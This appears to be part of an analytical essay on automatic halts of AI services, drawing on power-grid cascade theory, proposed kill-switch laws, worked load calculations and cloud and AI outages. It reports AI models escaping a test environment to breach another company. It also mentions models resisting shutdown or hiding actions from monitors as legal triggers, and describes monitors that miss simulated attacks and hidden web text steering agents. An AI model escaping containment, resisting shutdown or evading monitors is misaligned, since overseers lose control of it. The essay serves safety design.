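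In one experiment, Carreras, Lynch, Newman and Dobson (2003) let overloaded lines fail only once a minimum number were overloaded at the same time. This rule represents operators who can fix a few overloads but not many. Small blackouts became rarer and large ones more frequent. Fewer small failures led to fewer upgrades, so many lines were close to their limits by the time a failure got past the operators.

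This result depends heavily on the upgrade rule. Real owners also build lines to meet forecast demand and the N-1 criterion, without waiting for a blackout. If they kept adding capacity at the same rate after small blackouts became rarer, the effect would weaken or disappear. OPA's simplified power flows also leave out voltage and detailed relay behaviour, so it could not reproduce a cascade like Spain's.

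The heavy tail does not prove the theory either, because a model without any drift towards a critical point can also produce one. Stubna and Fowler (2003) applied such a model to blackouts. In it, designers spend limited resources protecting against the failures they expect. Carreras and colleagues later found that blackout sizes in OPA agreed reasonably well with records from the western grid. This supports OPA's statistics but does not show what would happen if an owner suppressed small blackouts.

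The claim is more convincing for some measures than for others. New lines or a wider voltage margin can prevent small blackouts and also give the grid more room to absorb a large disturbance. Operators who get better at rescuing an overloaded grid prevent small blackouts without adding any room, and their success can make upgrades easier to postpone.

Hidden failures are another reason to expect some effect of this kind. Every minor disturbance tests the relays around it under real conditions and reveals some of the defective ones. On a grid with fewer disturbances, defects can accumulate unless owners look for them.

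## Automatic halts across interconnected AI services

Competing companies own the main AI services, and many customers can switch to another service when their usual one fails. When one service stops, its demand can therefore shift to the others, much as power shifts to other lines when a transmission line disconnects. Companies and legislators are preparing ways to stop AI systems that behave dangerously. An automatic halt suspends an AI model, agent or service when a preset condition is met, without a human decision. If companies set up these halts separately, one could cause another. As of early December 2026, nobody has documented such a cascade, so the evidence comes from ordinary outages and from other industries.

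### What companies and governments can halt

Some halts are very narrow. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch to companies that use AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as databases and web browsers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that an operator can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. This halt is not automatic because an operator decides when to use it.

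OpenAI has come closer to an automatic halt in its own research. In July 2026, two of its models broke out of a locked-down test environment and breached Hugging Face, another AI company, according to Fortune (2026). *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring OpenAI introduced afterwards. Detectors continuously check a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

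A pause is therefore the default, but a person has to carry it out. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for the alert, so a dangerous run could continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. Axios reports that the company's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale, so it shut both models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). It also asked Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which resells the models, to revoke access for "all users in all regions" (LBC). Anthropic's other models kept running, and it restored Fable 5 about two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reports. The halt cut off much more access than the order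 required, just as a remote backup relay opens several lines to clear one fault.

A halt could also apply to the chips in a data centre. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that need valid authorisation to run. Slashdot describes a similar proposal, in which a regulator would periodically renew each chip's licence, and the chip would stop or slow down if the licence expired. This would be fully automatic, since nobody would have to order the halt. Stopping a whole computing site would also remove its electricity demand at once, as the data centre disconnections in Virginia did.

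In 2024, California's legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Before training a large model, developers would have needed the ability to carry out a full shutdown promptly. They would also have had to consider that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

Newsom returned to the idea in September 2026 with an executive order. Mills (2026) reports in *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline* that the order gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models. It also calls for an expert panel to develop safety measures, according to Chen (2026) in *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*.

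The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), Representative Ted Lieu's bill in the U.S. Congress, would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. They would have to be able to stop the model, suspend particular users and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include interference with a shutdown instruction, a model concealing its actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage.

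The bill requires companies to be able to halt their models but leaves each order to the Secretary, so it does not provide for automatic halts. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and graded measures, such as slowing a model down or moving dependent operations to an earlier version. But an emergency order only has to be proportionate to the incident, and the bill does not require the Secretary to check whether other services could take on the demand. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but must comply in the meantime or face a fine of up to $20 million a day.

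Frazier and Klaassen (2026) criticize such proposals in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, arguing that it remains unclear who would trigger a halt, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. An engineer would have to answer these three questions before installing a protective relay on a power grid.

### Four services at 80% of capacity

Suppose four AI services of equal size each run at 80% of capacity, and one halts. The load on the other three depends on how much of the halted service's demand moves to them. The table assumes they share that demand evenly.

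| Share of the halted service's demand that moves | Load on each of the other three |
|---|---|
| 100% | 107% |
| 75% | 100% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 25% | 87% |

If all the demand moves, the other services exceed their capacity and their own limits act. If three-quarters moves, they reach exactly 100%, with nothing left for fluctuation. In general, if n services each run at a load u and a share m of the halted service's demand moves, the load on each of the others is

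u × (1 + m/(n − 1)).

If a halted service's load all moves evenly to the remaining services, each of n equal services can safely run at up to (n − 1)/n of its capacity, the same rule as for the lines at Beck in 1965. Four services could therefore each run at up to 75%.

The effect of exceeding 100% load depends on the kind of limit. If the three services reject only the excess, they still serve 300 of the original 320 units of demand, leaving about 6% unserved. If the limit instead shuts down one service and all its demand moves to the other two, they each face a load of 160%. Rejecting some requests has the same purpose as load shedding on the grid.

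However, programs may resend rejected requests. If they resend every one a minute later, on top of the new requests, a load of 107% becomes 113% in the next minute and 120% in the one after. The demand may also be split unevenly between services. If three-quarters of the demand moves and half of that goes to one popular service, that service reaches 110% while the other two are at 95%.

The share of demand that moves depends largely on how customers have prepared. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, notes that an application built for one company's model switches automatically only if its developers have set this up beforehand. Doing so better protects each customer but increases the share of demand that moves at once. In the example, an increase from three-quarters of the demand to all of it is enough to overload the other services.

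### Health checks that removed working servers

AWS had a long outage in its northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the automatic system that updates DNS, the directory computers use to find one another. Two copies of a program were updating the entry for DynamoDB, a widely used database. One had been delayed and installed an old version, which the other then deleted as out of date, leaving the entry empty. The delayed copy had checked that its version was newer than the one in use, but only before the delay. Like the relay setting at Beck, the check was correct when it was made but no longer correct when it mattered.

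Several hours later, a protective system began to remove working equipment. AWS uses load balancers to spread traffic across servers, and automatic health checks to remove any that fail to respond. New servers went into service before receiving their network settings, so some checks failed even though the equipment was healthy. Servers were repeatedly removed and restored as the results alternated between pass and fail. The extra work slowed the health checks, and the delays triggered automatic failover, which took more capacity out of service. Applications left with too little capacity for their load had more connection failures.

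AWS detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. Pacific time. At 9:36 engineers switched off the automatic failover, and the healthy servers came back into use. Relay engineers would call the removal of healthy servers a failure of security, meaning that a protective system acted when it should not have.

AWS then promised a "velocity control mechanism" to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove during such a failover. Suppose a service has 100 servers and needs 60. If faulty checks reject 50 healthy servers, removing them all leaves only 50, but a limit of 20 removals leaves 80. If 30 servers have really failed, though, the same limit keeps 10 of them in service, and about one request in eight goes to a broken server until someone intervenes.

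Restarting also caused trouble. The physical servers in the region each needed a "lease", a kind of registration that expires unless a management system renews it. Many leases expired while the database was unavailable. When the database returned at 2:25 a.m., the management system had so many leases to renew that they expired again before it could finish, which created more work. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, and all the leases were back by 5:28, about three hours after the database returned. This stage of the recovery took longer than the original database failure.

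### Trading halts on 24 August 2015

US stock exchanges have used automatic halts for years. In May 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved "limit up-limit down", a mechanism that prevents trades in a share after a large, sudden price move. The SEC also approved changes to the separate halts that stop the whole market, according to its *Investor Bulletin*.

Share prices fell sharply when trading opened on 24 August 2015. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* summarises the SEC's later findings. Safeguards on the New York Stock Exchange kept nearly half of the securities held by exchange-traded funds from opening on time. These funds hold a collection of shares and are themselves traded like a share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying the fund when it is too cheap, but that is hard when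 many of the holdings have no current price. Fund prices fell rapidly, setting off 1,278 trading halts.

The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* attributes all 1,278 halts to 327 exchange-traded products. The total probably also includes some halts in ordinary shares, because Markets Media quotes an estimate that funds accounted for about 85% of the day's halts. That estimate implies around 1,090 fund halts, an average of more than three per product, so many funds must have resumed trading and then halted again.

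In this case, one safeguard helped trigger another by removing information that traders needed, whereas a trip on a grid mainly shifts load. Something similar could happen if one AI service checked the work of another company's agents and those agents were set to stop whenever the check was unavailable. The delayed openings are only a partial explanation, however, since the SEC also found extreme volatility in a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100, whose shares are listed on a different exchange.

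Katten, a law firm, notes that the SEC's research also covered the exchanges' lack of a uniform approach. Each exchange had tested its own procedures for years, but the problem that morning was how they worked together.

### Outages at AI companies

The closest AI case so far took place inside one company. On 4 March 2026, a protective control had paused part of the system that assigns computing capacity to OpenAI's models. Other automatic systems kept queuing instructions based on information that was going out of date. The pause itself did no reported harm, but when it ended, all the queued instructions ran at once and removed several groups of servers from service. OpenAI reports that errors rose for about 30 minutes, until engineers reassigned the capacity by hand.

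On 23 July, network maintenance at an infrastructure provider disrupted OpenAI's services, according to OpenAI. Service first recovered at 11:16 a.m., but the provider's automatic defence against floods of hostile traffic then caused a second disruption, which lasted until about 2:26 p.m. OpenAI does not explain in its summary what triggered the defence. Traffic from returning users may have resembled an attack, as heavy load resembled a fault to the relays in Ohio, but this is a guess.

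On 3 September 2026 ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all disrupted at the same time for 93 minutes, by Ticong's calculation. Claude and Grok had trouble first, and ChatGPT followed more than an hour later. OpenAI blamed a routing error. Mathrubhumi found no verified evidence that users leaving Claude had caused the ChatGPT outage, although the order of the outages would fit such a shift in demand. Grok's owner, SpaceXAI, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". A failure at a shared computing site could bring down several services without any of them overloading another, but none of the companies has linked the outages.

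Demand moves between AI services. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* describes an overload at Claude after ChatGPT users had spent weeks trying other services. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* reports that the AI search service Perplexity also went down during an earlier outage of both ChatGPT and Claude, and that Perplexity cited a surge in requests. These cases support the first step of the four-service example, but neither involved an automatic halt for safety.

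### How far the comparison with the grid holds

Companies that buy the same monitoring software or follow the same legal definitions may end up with the same triggers, just as data centres in Virginia had the same disturbance counters. If a popular web page contained hidden text that made AI agents behave strangely, agents from several companies could read it within minutes and set off similar alarms. Their services would then halt together, even if no demand had moved between them.

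Companies and customers also know little about one another's settings. OpenAI has published its 30-minute rule but not the level of suspicion that raises an alert. A hospital that relies on an AI service cannot tell how close it is to a halt, and neither can the company that would receive its requests after a halt. In South Australia in 2016, the grid operator also did not know about the limit that disconnected the wind farms.

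When a power line opens, its load shifts immediately to other lines, but users of a halted AI service can choose another service, wait or give up. Some work can run overnight instead. A company can also refuse excess requests without damaging anything, whereas an overloaded line may sag into a tree.

Halting a model also leaves its computers intact. If the halted service in the example moved half of its users to an earlier model on the same machines, at most half of its demand would go elsewhere, and the other three services would reach no more than 93%. This would not work if the halt applied to the chips or the whole site, or if the earlier model had the same problem.

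A breaker is either open or closed, but a company can halt part of an AI service by suspending one account, disabling web access or slowing the model down. These options give designers more ways to avoid moving a large amount of demand at once.

Automatic halts are also more dangerous than grid trips because a person who learned what triggers one could provoke it on purpose, perhaps to extort money or to disable a service that others depend on. Lightning, by contrast, isn't aimed at the line whose loss would do the most damage. Slashdot's account of the chip-licence proposal includes a warning that a badly designed switch could become a target for cybercriminals. Adding triggers makes a missed danger less likely but gives an attacker more ways to cause an outage.

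Failing to act may also do much more harm. A grid has backup relays for a missed fault, but if an AI company fails to stop a dangerous model, other companies' controls may be unable to. An outage of several hours could be minor compared with a serious attack on a hospital or power grid that it prevented.

### Whether to wait for a person

The most obvious reason to make a halt automatic is speed. The campaign group ControlAI points out in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. The group wants governments to be able to stop several companies at once. But if two of the four services in the example halted together and all their demand moved to the other two, those would face a load of 160%.

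An automatic halt also commits a company in advance to stopping. People may hesitate to stop a valuable system because doing so means accepting a certain loss to avoid an uncertain danger. Consolidated Edison's operator hesitated too long in 1965. After the Hugging Face breach, experts told Fortune that OpenAI's models may already have crossed a risk level at which the company's own policy was supposed to require pausing their development. A condition for halting is harder to reinterpret under pressure when it is built into software than when it is written in a policy document.

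These advantages depend on detecting the danger. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. An automatic halt connected to it would have acted quickly on those eight but never on the 20. The attacks were designed for the test, so the figures may not apply to ordinary use.

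The case against automatic halts is that needless ones can harm people who rely on the service. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt day-to-day operations around the world and that organisations need a plan for it. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, goes further and argues that the switch itself would bring about the disaster. That is an overstatement for halts in general, since suspending one agent is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it is a more serious concern for a mandatory switch that can stop a service on which hospitals or utilities depend.

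A simple calculation shows why the size of the halt matters. Suppose that a needless halt costs H, that failing to stop a dangerous system costs D, and that halting prevents the damage completely. On average, it is worth halting when the probability of danger is above

H/(H + D).

The table uses invented costs for the halts and sets D at $100 million, the level of damage in the AI Kill Switch Act.

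| What halts | Cost if needless | Halt if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | $1,000 | 0.001% |
| One service | $1 million | 1% |
| One service, followed by others | $20 million | 17% |

Stopping one agent is therefore worthwhile on very weak evidence. The possibility of a cascade raises the threshold for halting a service from 1% to 17%, but the company may ignore this because others would bear most of the extra losses. Power plant owners have a similar reason to set their relays too tightly.

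The answer also depends heavily on D. If failing to act could cost $10 billion, the last threshold drops to 0.2%. People who expect damage on that scale can reasonably accept hundreds of needless halts to prevent one disaster, but others who find it far-fetched will consider those halts reckless. Better engineering can reduce the cost of a halt, but the two groups would still disagree about how much damage to expect.

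The case for an automatic halt is strong for a single agent or training run, because few people depend on it and staff can restart it easily. For a large public service, OpenAI's rule for its own research may be a better model. Under that rule, a pause is the default unless people establish within a short, fixed time that the alarm is false. The time limit would have to be much shorter than 30 minutes if the suspected harm could be complete within a few minutes.

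### Checks for a designer

A designer can start by asking who needs to know the halt settings. Publishing the exact signs that trigger a halt would help an attacker provoke or avoid one. But a company can safely tell its customers which parts of the service might stop, how much warning they would get and what would remain available. It can share the exact limits confidentially with a regulator or a joint technical group, which can look for identical settings across companies.

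The halt should normally begin with the smallest part that contains the danger. A company might suspend one agent, then the account, then the model's access to outside tools, and finally the model itself. As with load shedding, each stage needs enough time to work before the next one begins. If the evidence suggests a severe and fast-moving danger, the company should suspend the model immediately.

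The designer then has to check that the other services can handle a halted service's demand. For four equal services, the formula above allows each to run at 75% of capacity if all of that demand moves to the others, and at 80% if three-quarters does. A company that expects higher loads can keep an earlier model ready or decide in advance which work to refuse. During the October 2025 outage, AWS slowed tasks that could wait so that its remaining capacity could serve urgent requests. Customers also have to avoid all choosing the same backup service.

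Staggering automatic halts can prevent several services from acting at the same moment. If one service begins to refuse low-priority work at 90% of capacity and another at 95%, the second needs to act only if the first step was not enough. Staggering helps only if the early action reduces total demand. If the first service sends its users to the second, the overload is only postponed. Staggering is also a poor idea when the trigger is a real danger, because the slowest service to halt would remain exposed for longest.

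Exercises can reveal whether these arrangements work. Ticong suggests temporarily removing the main model from a workflow and checking that employees can finish the same task with the backup. This is a useful test for one customer, but it will succeed even if thousands of others rely on the same spare capacity. A joint exercise would have many customers switch together, first in a simulation and then with a small part of the real traffic. It could also include a false alarm, to see whether staff recognise it and how far the halt spreads before they do.

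Finally, each halt needs a rule for ending it. For a halt caused by dangerous behaviour, the rule should specify who can restart the system and what evidence they need. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reviewed its paused research workloads one at a time and let some resume only after changes. The restart also has to be gradual, and the system should discard outdated queued instructions. OpenAI has promised safeguards against running large batches of them after a long pause, and AWS plans to limit incoming work based on queue length.

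The size of the backlog roughly indicates how long a restart will take. Suppose a service can handle 100 units of work an hour, normally receives 80, and halts for an hour while all its users wait. It restarts with a backlog of 80 units and spare capacity of only 20 units an hour, so it needs four hours to catch up. During those four hours it runs at full capacity and can't take on extra demand if another service halts.
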